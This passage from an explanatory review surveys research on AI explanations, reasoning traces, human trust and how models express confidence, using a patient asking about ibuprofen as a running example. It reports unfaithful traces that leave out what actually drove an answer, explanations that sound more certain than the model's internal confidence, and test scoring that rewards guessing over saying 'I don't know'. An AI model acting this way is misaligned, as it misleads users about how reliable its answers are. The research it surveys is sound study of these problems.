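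In the same study, model predictors appeared to gain far more from explanations than people did. However, the models could decline to guess, which counted as an error, while people had to guess every time. In one typical comparison, explanations raised GPT-4.1's overall accuracy from 62% to 81%, but its accuracy when it did guess rose only from 84% to 89%. Most of the improvement came from guessing more often.

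The models' predictions also matched the people's only about 60% of the time. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) justifies using a model in place of people by citing a positive correlation between model-based scores and people's ratings of how useful explanations are. This correlation may be enough to rank types of explanation, but it does not show that people would benefit from explanations as much as models do.

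When the predictor is a model, it may also make little use of the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that predictors often did well by solving the task themselves. In one test, predictors scored 71% both with a useful explanation, which associated dentists with teeth and dentistry, and with a poor one, which displayed words such as "scholarship" and "professor". Mayne and colleagues account for this skill by subtracting the predictor's accuracy without explanations. But their results don't show how much explanations would help a reader who knows less than the predictor.

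### Less tidy questions

Tables of patients or employees suit explanations unusually well because each case contains only about a dozen facts that could matter, far fewer than a real conversation contains. Karvonen and colleagues used an AI agent to find odd behaviour in responses to mostly real user prompts, and then change the prompts to see what caused it.

When Gemma 3 27B explained a program that produced random numbers, it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 runs. The program called two of its values "max" and "min", although it did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. With the values renamed "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30 runs.

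The researchers then asked two Qwen models to explain their own odd behaviour. These explanations did not improve the predictions of any of five models, from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers suggest that their results may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because that study had models classify tabular cases, while theirs examined unusual mistakes on open-ended prompts.

Training the models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the new explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) also uses predictability as a training target. According to Karvonen and colleagues, that method improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 on more general questions.

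Findings differ on which form of explanation is best. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that step-by-step reasoning improved exact predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points in a reading task, while post-hoc explanations improved them by only 3 to 4. An earlier study by Hong and Roth found no clear difference. In Mayne and colleagues' study, short explanations worked better than full traces for the Qwen 3 models.

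In the reading task, a fixed template that quoted the sentence with the most influence on the answer improved predictions by 10 to 17 points. The improvement fell to about 2 points when a language model turned the same kind of evidence into smoother prose.

### Is predictive value the same as faithfulness?

An explanation can help users predict a model's behaviour without being faithful, although Mayne and colleagues treat predictive value as a measure of faithfulness. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it described the method children learn at school, although its network had used a different one. An observer who believed the description would still predict most of the model's other sums correctly, because both methods usually give the right total. In the reading task, Hong and Roth found that Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 percentage points, but also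 improved predictions of other models' answers by 18, because much of its value came from information about the passage rather than about Llama.

A faithful explanation can also fail to help users predict the model's behaviour. In another dilemma about a self-driving car, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily because the two outcomes were equivalent. If that was true, no observer could reliably predict its next choice, and the explanation would score badly even though it was honest. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't assess such an explanation without running the model repeatedly.

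A wrong prediction is more informative when the model behaves consistently. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model always included *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first in the list, and its trace gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs. Popularity may have played some part, but the trace left out the most important cause, which was the show's position in the list.

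For the woman asking about a diuretic, an explanation's predictive value matters more than its faithfulness, because she wants to know what the chatbot would have answered if her question had been different. She can find that out by typing the changed question, so an explanation would help her most if it pointed out a factor she would not have thought to change. Most people, for example, would not think to change a show's position in a list.

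## What do people come to believe when they read a model's reasoning?

After the woman with the sore back reads the reply about ibuprofen, she has some degree of confidence that the answer is right. She may also have views on whether the reasoning is sound, how the chatbot got from one step to the next, and how well she now understands the question. Researchers have tested each of these beliefs against the facts. In most of their experiments, reading a model's reasoning raised people's confidence or trust more than it improved their judgment.

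### Confidence in the answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. The 301 participants judged answers from three models that are now out of date. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions in a word or two. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's explanations of its answers, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Few participants knew enough to answer the exam questions unaided.

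When a model chooses between options A to D, it assigns each a probability, which users don't normally see. The researchers used the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

They measured calibration with a standard score called expected calibration error. To calculate it, sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, giving larger groups more weight:

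expected calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose a reader is 90% confident in each of 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and 60% confident in each of another 100, of which 50 are right. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.30 in the first group and 0.10 in the second. The groups are the same size, so the error is the simple average, 0.20. A perfectly calibrated reader would have an error of 0. The error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If 70 of the second hundred had been right, it would still be 0.20, although the reader would have been underconfident about that group.

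The discrimination score is the probability that the reader had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' calibration error and the model's. The discrimination gap is the same comparison for discrimination. The last column of the table covers explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence.

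| Measure and model | Model's own confidence | Readers, default explanation | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| Discrimination, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| Discrimination, GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

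With the default explanations, readers' calibration error on the exam questions was about two and a half times the model's for GPT-3.5 and nearly twice the model's for PaLM 2, mainly because readers were overconfident. For GPT-4o, the calibration gap was only 0.024, and readers' average confidence in its answers was not far off. But the discrimination gap was the largest of the three, and readers could barely tell which of GPT-4o's answers to doubt.

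Some of the overconfidence may have been reasonable. The researchers chose questions from across the whole range of model confidence, so the sets contained more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample, so someone who expected its usual performance would have been too confident. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which scored about 50% on both the chosen questions and the full set. It also can't easily explain the discrimination gap, because a reader who expects too much of a model overall can still trust some of its answers more than others.

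People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better. With GPT-3.5's explanations, their discrimination was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Length and wording

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues altered the explanations. Each one opened with a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and shorter ones were about 24 to 34 words. The rest gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words.

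Readers' confidence closely followed how sure the model said it was. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, whatever level of confidence it expressed. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination between the two averaged 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word statements. Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to the model's real confidence, so "I am sure" appeared as often when that confidence was low as when it was high.

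The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the judgments in which it did, such as "not sure" on an answer to which the model gave a low probability. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, as the table shows. Another experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less certain, gave similar results.

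These improvements come from a simulation. The figures in the table are probably somewhat optimistic, because for each experiment the researchers chose the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the boundaries they tried, GPT-3.5's readers had a calibration error of 0.203 and discrimination of 0.649. These results are worse than the matched figures in the table, but still better than those with the default explanations.

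Matched wording made participants' confidence better informed, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Matched wording didn't improve their choices because someone who learns that answer B is doubtful still has to know whether to pick A, C or D. The woman is in a better position than these participants because she can ask a pharmacist if the reply leaves her doubtful about ibuprofen.

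Steyvers and colleagues offer two conjectures about why a model with fairly good internal confidence would write explanations that hide it. Developers train models on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training may favour text that is more convincing than it should be. Alternatively, once a model has written an answer, it may generate whatever text best fits that answer, which will usually be a firm defence. These experiments did not test either conjecture, and both could be right.

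### Confidence in one's own work

People who use a model's reasoning to solve a problem can also misjudge how well they have done. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems like those in the American law school entrance test. Everyone had to consult an AI assistant at least once on each problem. One group saw only the assistant's answer, another saw the answer with a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw a full reasoning trace before the answer. The researchers had chosen the problems so that the assistant would get five out of ten right.

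| | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Average overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the assistant, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The comparison between the answer-only and summary groups is the cleanest, because both used GPT-5. Summaries raised trust, but they did not increase the number of problems people solved or reliably change how far people overestimated their scores. The summary group took 59 minutes on average, compared with 43 for the answer-only group, although some of that time went on extra questions about the reasoning.

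The full-trace group did worst, but the trace may not be the reason. GPT-5's full traces aren't available, so this group used a different model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. The two models solved the same number of the chosen problems, but they may have differed in style and in how persuasive their mistakes were. Participants in this group also had to press a button to see the final answer, and could go on without seeing it. The researchers think the button should have helped by giving people time to think. Even so, the study can't separate the effect of a long trace from the effects of the model and the button.

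In every group, people's estimates of their own scores correlated only weakly with their actual scores (about 0.1), even though the researchers had promised a small bonus for a correct estimate. People were slightly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, by 5 to 7 points on a 100-point scale, and neither kind of reasoning widened that gap. Those who saw reasoning rated their confidence in the assistant's answers at about 77 out of 100 on average, although half of those answers were wrong.

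People who said they carefully planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking while using AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did. The correlation was weak (about 0.15 to 0.18), but it suggests that users' belief that they were careful is poor evidence that they were.

Participants' comments show that they used the reasoning in different ways. In the full-trace group, 35% treated the assistant as their main source of answers, and one reported having "just followed exactly what it suggested". Another 31% let the trace guide them through the problem. Only 21% worked out an answer first and then compared it with the assistant's reasoning, versus 29% in the summary group. About 10% found the trace a burden, including one who asked the assistant to "dumb it down".

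The woman's panel is most like the summary in this experiment, except that she has to click to open it, while participants saw the summary whether they wanted to or not. People who click may be more sceptical or more curious than average, so the effect on them could be larger or smaller.

### Finding faults in the reasoning

Reasoning may be useful mainly because it lets readers catch mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with moral judgments. Each of 800 people saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a chain of reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. They then said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

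The researchers started with reasoning they had checked for errors. They left some of it unchanged and introduced one flaw into the rest. They removed a step the conclusion needed, made one step contradict another, or added a detail that was not in the picture or the description. They also varied the verdict so that it matched the label in an existing collection of moral scenarios half the time. A "right" verdict here means one that agrees with the people who labelled the collection.

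| Reasoning | Flagged as containing an error, overall | When the verdict was right | When the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

People caught about two-thirds of the contradictions and invented details but only 39% of the omissions. Omissions are harder to spot because the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page. The ibuprofen reply has this kind of flaw, since it doesn't mention diuretics.

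Some of the missed omissions may not have been failures, because, as Park and colleagues point out, readers may have filled in the missing step themselves and thought it too obvious to state. But people who missed an error agreed with the verdict almost as much as people who read clean reasoning, averaging 4.08 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.21. People who spotted an error averaged 3.30. In 27.5% of the cases with a missing step, the participant both failed to notice it and reported high agreement or trust, about twice the rate for the other flaws.

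Asking another model to check may not solve the problem. Park and colleagues gave the same task to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and omissions were also the hardest for all of them. Telling a model specifically to look for omissions helped it catch 90% of them, but it also raised false alarms on half of the clean reasoning.

People also flagged errors less often when the reasoning sounded confident. The researchers reworded some of the reasoning with phrases such as "it is evident that" and some with words such as "might" and "perhaps". People flagged errors in 40.5% of cases with the confident wording, 47.0% with the original wording and 50.4% with the cautious wording. These rates are too low to be averages for flawed reasoning alone, so they probably include false alarms on clean reasoning, and part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. But the effect was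 strongest for omissions, where a drop in detection would harm readers most. Tone barely changed how much people agreed with the verdict or said they trusted the system.

Ordinary readers probably notice errors less often than these detection rates suggest. The study asked participants directly whether the reasoning contained an error, which is a strong hint to look for one, and the woman gets no such hint when she opens her panel.

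### Which format helps readers find errors?

Lim and colleagues tested whether a better layout would help people find errors in a model's reasoning. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them reasoning from GPT-5 in six formats. Some traces were correct, and the researchers had inserted a single mistake into the others. Participants looked for errors and then chose the format they liked best.

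| Format | Preferred by | False alarms on correct traces | Inserted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning chosen by majority vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

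The most popular format, which stated a plan before carrying it out, was among the worst for finding errors. Readers located 57% of the mistakes in it, compared with 95.5% in plain step-by-step reasoning. The format readers most often chose as best for critical evaluation split the problem into a series of smaller ones, but it had the highest rate of false alarms.

The figures for false alarms are weak evidence, though. Each participant judged each format once, with or without an error, so each percentage is based on roughly 25 judgments. The 7.7% and 20.8% could represent two false alarms and five. The difference in how often participants located errors in the plan and in the plain steps is much larger and harder to attribute to chance. A developer who chose the layout users said they liked could well choose one that makes mistakes harder to find.

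Headings and plans made the overall organisation slightly easier to see. With the template format, 64% of participants identified a point where the reasoning changed direction, compared with 58% for plain steps. But they disagreed more about which step led most directly to the answer than they did with plain steps.

### Which steps influenced the next ones?

Readers also form beliefs about how the model got from one step to another. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested these beliefs in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, using traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote while solving school maths problems. They deleted only one sentence from a trace and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new sentence differed in meaning from the original, they concluded that the deleted sentence had influenced the original.

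They then showed 80 people with university degrees a trace with one sentence highlighted, and asked which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. As a hint, participants also saw how the highlighted sentence would have begun without the correct earlier sentence. On average they chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Participants spent close to a minute on each question, and taking longer didn't help.

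In one problem, a man named James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The highlighted sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," rather than the obvious one, an earlier sentence that repeats the facts of the problem, including the 60 metres. When the researchers deleted the "Hmm" sentence, the model went on to write something else.

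On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only about 40% of the time. Accuracy was 38% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21% on Qwen3's. The Qwen3 figure is below chance, so readers of its traces often shared the same wrong idea of what mattered rather than simply guessing.

The study by Levy and colleagues shows that people can't reconstruct the sequence of causes in a trace by reading it. It doesn't show that they misunderstand the argument, so it supports a narrower conclusion than the researchers' own, which is that people and models use this kind of text in fundamentally different ways. James's 60 metres also appear in the original question, so the model could still find them after the researchers deleted the sentence that repeated them. The test therefore tends to miss sentences whose content appears elsewhere and to pick out ones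 that influence what the model writes next. A reader who chose the sentence about the 60 metres was wrong about what prompted the next line, but she may have been right about which facts the final answer depended on.

The order of sentences matters to the woman mainly if she uses the trace to work out why the chatbot reassured her. A stray remark early in the trace could have shaped the rest of it, but she would probably pick a sentence about kidneys as the explanation.

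### Why does reasoning make people more confident?

Researchers have proposed that people mistake ease of reading for understanding, that they stop looking for faults once they agree with the conclusion, and that they take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. All three could happen at once, but they lead to different predictions.

Fernandes and colleagues favour ease of reading as the explanation. They asked participants how interesting and exciting the assistant was to use, and found that those who rated it more highly overestimated their own scores more. Once the analysis accounted for these ratings, trust in the assistant no longer predicted overestimation. The researchers think people mistook a smooth, pleasant exchange for good work of their own.

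The evidence for this explanation is thin, though it is plausible. Interest and excitement are different from ease of reading, and on the questionnaire's separate scale for clarity and ease of use, summaries scored about the same as bare answers. People also gave their ratings after the task, so those who thought they had done well may have enjoyed it more as a result. And summaries had not reliably increased overestimation, so there is little increase for enjoyment to explain.

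The effect of length in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments also fits this account poorly. A 115-word explanation takes more effort to read than a nine-word statement, yet it gave readers more confidence in the answer. This result fits better with the idea that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence. Someone who can say a lot about a subject usually knows something about it, so a reader who can't judge the content may judge by the length instead. Fernandes and colleagues cite an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no real content still influenced trust. But length is a poor sign of a language model's competence, because a model can produce as long an explanation for a wrong answer as for a right one.

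Park and colleagues' study provides the best evidence on agreement with the verdict. Agreement and trust were correlated at 0.82, and both tended to be lower when people had flagged an error. The correlation doesn't show which came first. Agreeing with a verdict may make people less critical, but finding an error may also make them disagree. The researchers say they have not shown that agreement reduces attention.

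Their results also show that people told flawed reasoning from clean reasoning about equally well whether the model's verdict was right or wrong. The verdict mainly changed how readily they said that something was wrong. When it was right, people flagged 31% of missing steps and 4% of clean reasoning. When it was wrong, they flagged 48% and 27%. Subtracting the false alarms leaves 27 percentage points for right verdicts and 21 for wrong ones. The corresponding figures are 51 and 55 for contradictions, and 47 and 51 for invented details.

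A reader who dislikes a conclusion objects more often, but some of her objections are mistaken, so she doesn't necessarily judge the reasoning more accurately. If the woman hopes to take the ibuprofen, she may overlook a gap in a reply that says she can. If the chatbot had told her not to take it, she might have found fault with a good argument.

No experiment here varied ease of reading while keeping length, content and verdict the same, so its separate effect is unknown. The competence account best explains why extra text raises confidence, and agreement helps explain when people complain about the reasoning.

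### What users do in real conversations

Experiments ask people to rate their confidence or look for errors, but in ordinary use people can carry on without doing either. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined what users did next in 489,283 pairs of answers and replies. The pairs came from two collections of real conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, running up to October 2025.

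About three-quarters of the pairs contained a claim or recommendation that the user could have checked, followed by a reply that engaged with it. In 28.7% of these, the user checked the answer, for example by asking for a source, or challenged it, such as by offering a correction. In the other 71%, the user went ahead without visible objection. This figure doesn't measure how many answers were believed, because some users will have looked the answer up elsewhere and others may have had doubts and moved on.

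How often users checked or challenged answers varied widely. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth did so for at least 70% of the answers. These conversations made up 14% of those about technical help and 5% of those about writing. This may be partly because people who run suggested code quickly find out whether it works.

Answers often sounded well supported but gave users little to check. Nearly 32% appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, while 1.3% contained a written web address. A small manual check found that about a third of the detected appeals were mistakes, so the true share may be nearer 21%. The saved records had also lost some links that users would have seen. Even allowing for both problems, answers appealed to authority far more often than they gave sources.

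People checked and challenged answers with such language somewhat more often than other answers, which suggests that it didn't simply lull them. But the study was observational, and models may mention authorities mostly on subjects where users already have reason to be careful.

Visible reasoning had no consistent relationship with what users did. In one collection, users who questioned an answer with a saved reasoning trace leaned towards challenging it rather than asking for support, and in the other they leaned the opposite way. Both differences were small. The collections covered different models and kinds of user, and people had chosen to share their conversations, so neither result is strong evidence about a typical user. Another limitation is that a language model sorted the replies, although a person who reviewed a sample agreed with about nine in ten of its "check" or "challenge"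 labels.

### When explanations reduce overreliance

Explanations can make people more skeptical when the reasoning is visibly flawed. In Park and colleagues' study, contradictions in the reasoning lowered average trust from 3.23 to 2.33 on a seven-point scale, and invented details lowered it to 2.22. People who had seen only the verdict would have had no such warning. The researchers put the same flaws into the reasoning for right and wrong verdicts, so participants became less willing to accept either. Outside the laboratory, bad reasoning is probably more common behind wrong answers, so the same caution would serve readers better.

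Participants in Fernandes and colleagues' study also did more than copy the assistant. The assistant got five problems right, and all three groups averaged more than that. The answer-only group did so with no reasoning to read, so the reasoning can't explain why participants outscored the assistant.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) offer a well-known explanation of when people overrely, in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. Later papers describe this explanation in ways that are hard to reconcile. Lim and colleagues cite it for the claim that people check an answer only when the effort is low enough. Fernandes and colleagues take it to predict that explanations that demand effort will reduce overreliance, and they present the poor results of their full-trace group as evidence against it.

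Lim and colleagues' version fits the other evidence better. It matches Fok and Weld's finding that explanations help when they make an answer easy to verify. A long trace about a logic problem takes a lot of work to check, so if Lim and colleagues are right, people should skim it and go along with the answer, as many in the full-trace group said they did. Something similar may have happened when Palod and colleagues showed participants arguments for and against an answer. People accepted somewhat fewer wrong answers when they saw both sides than when they saw the answer alone, perhaps because they didn't have to think of an objection themselves, though the difference could also be due to chance.

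## How should a model say how sure it is?

The ibuprofen reply would help the woman more if she knew how likely it was to be right. A chatbot can add "90% sure" to an answer, but the figure is useful only if it is based on something that predicts whether the model's answers are right. Researchers get confidence figures from the probabilities the model computes as it writes, a number it states, and how often it gives the same answer when asked the question again.

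### Where a confidence figure comes from

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. This works well as a measure of confidence for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one letter. In ordinary prose, the model may split its probability between "a few days is fine" and "short-term use is acceptable", so each looks unlikely although they mean the same thing. Reasoning traces can make an answer look too certain. Once a trace contains "so the answer is B", the final answer is almost certain to be B, however bad the reasoning was.

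Later training can also distort these probabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the model's probabilities on exam questions matched its accuracy closely after the first stage of training, but much less closely after the training that turned it into an assistant.

Any chatbot will state its confidence as a number if asked, but it generates that number as it generates any other text, and the number may not match its accuracy. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models that did not reason at length, and found that the reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. But *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models often stated confidence above 85% even when they were wrong, and that longer reasoning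 made them more overconfident. Both findings can be true, because a model can be better calibrated than a similar one and still be badly overconfident.

Users can gauge how sure a model is by asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers, which requires no access to the model's internals. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn. Someone who saw only one answer might have believed it, but the disagreement among the three shows that the model was guessing.

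For longer answers, a program has to decide which ones agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* by grouping answers with the same meaning before measuring how much they varied. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, their measure had a discrimination score of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that treated different wordings as different answers. The method requires several runs per question, and it can't detect an error that the model makes every time, as may happen when the model has learned a popular misconception.

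All these figures describe how the model responds to the question it received. Pinhanez (2021) argues in *Expose Uncertainty, Instill Distrust, Avoid Explanations* that real uncertainty also includes errors in the training data and changes in the world since training. For example, systems that predicted stock prices became less reliable when the COVID-19 pandemic began, whatever confidence they reported. Similarly, a chatbot could report 95% confidence in its answer about healthy adults without having any information about this woman's kidneys.

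### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that two stages of training lead a model to guess when it can't recall a fact, rather than say that it doesn't know. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate a large body of text, but it learns little about facts that follow no pattern and rarely appear in that text. They predict that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

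Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers judge models largely by tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is:

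average score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) "I don't know" scores zero under both systems in the table.

| Chance that the answer is right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 |
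| 70% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the confidence threshold in the instructions, so a model can adjust how readily it answers. Otherwise, developers will argue about which penalty is fair, and a model that declines to answer when unsure may score lower than one that guesses, because the unstated penalty was small. They also want the best-known tests to adopt the rule, because a few separate tests for invented facts would have little influence. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

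*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts this argument and adds that training on people's preferences rewards answers that sound confident, which Steyvers and colleagues also suspected. Changing how tests are marked would not remove that incentive.

In a more hostile reply, published in The Conversation as *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Xing (2025) argued that users would quickly abandon a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to 30% of their questions. This objection applies to the remedy, not the diagnosis. Xing also assumes that a model must either answer confidently or refuse, although it could give its best guess and label it as one.

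Kalai and colleagues show that the usual grading rewards guessing, but they did not train models under both that grading and an alternative to measure how much guessing the usual grading causes.

### How often current models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a test called AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the current version as 3,000 private questions that models answer in their own words, without tools such as web search. The company reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* defines as:

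hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that the model did not get right. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions, which may be a small share of the whole test.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The company also publishes a score that deducts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. Readers can use these figures to work out roughly how each model did on 100 questions and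 how it would have scored with three points deducted for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 | 42 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gives the most right answers of the three, so it would rank first without a penalty. With a penalty of 3, it falls far behind, although it might have declined more questions if it had been told about the penalty. The important comparison for a user is how often each model is right when it answers. Leaving aside partly right answers, Carbon was right about 93% of the time, compared with 79% for Opus. Someone who can check answers might reasonably prefer Opus, because it gives more right ones. The woman,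 who can't easily check, would be safer with Carbon on questions like these.

A model can have a low rate without knowing much, since one that declined every question would score 0%. On the older version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

Guessing rates can also change quickly. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall in the guessing rate from 92% to 51% at maximum effort with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly. So developers can reduce guessing without lowering accuracy, though these figures don't show how they did it.

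The company has partly adopted the kind of reform Kalai and colleagues wanted. In its main ranking of models, accuracy on AA-Omniscience now counts for 10% and avoiding wrong answers for 5%. Under this weighting, given Carbon's results, an extra answer would raise Carbon's score only if it had more than about a 58% chance of being right. But other tests in the ranking, including a 1,000-question exam that counts for 10%, still score answers only as right or wrong.

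### Words, numbers and ranges

A model with a good confidence figure still has to communicate it, and people read words such as "likely" very differently. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, found this out in 1951 after his office reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would attack Yugoslavia. Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

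The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, defines the words it uses for probability. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of 66–100%, "very likely" means 90–100%, and "unlikely" means 0–33%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested this scale on members of the public in 24 countries. People read the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their readings were closer to the official scale when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the word. Readers can easily miss a definition given elsewhere, and a chatbot's users have no official scale to consult.

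Vague words can also lead people to overestimate a risk. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, told some patients that constipation was a "common" side effect of a drug and gave others the figure of 2.5%. On average, those who read "common" put the risk at 34%, while those who saw the figure put it at 8%, which was still too high but much closer.

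A model should also make clear what its percentage refers to. "There is a 90% chance this is safe" could mean that 90 out of 100 people like the user come to no harm, or that 90 out of 100 such answers from the chatbot are right. The first would be alarming if said of a painkiller, while the second concerns only the quality of the advice. People misread weather forecasts in a similar way. *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) found that many Europeans thought it would rain for 30% of the day, or over 30% of the area. Forecasters mean that it rains on 30% of the days with such a forecast.

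Ranges work better for quantities than for yes-or-no questions. "The pain usually eases within three to seven days" gives the woman a better idea of what to expect than "about five days". But if the chatbot says it is "70 to 90% sure" that ibuprofen is safe, she may not know what to do with the extra figure. Explaining why the figure isn't more precise would help her more. The climate panel does something similar by rating how strong the evidence is, and how well it agrees, on a separate scale from probability.

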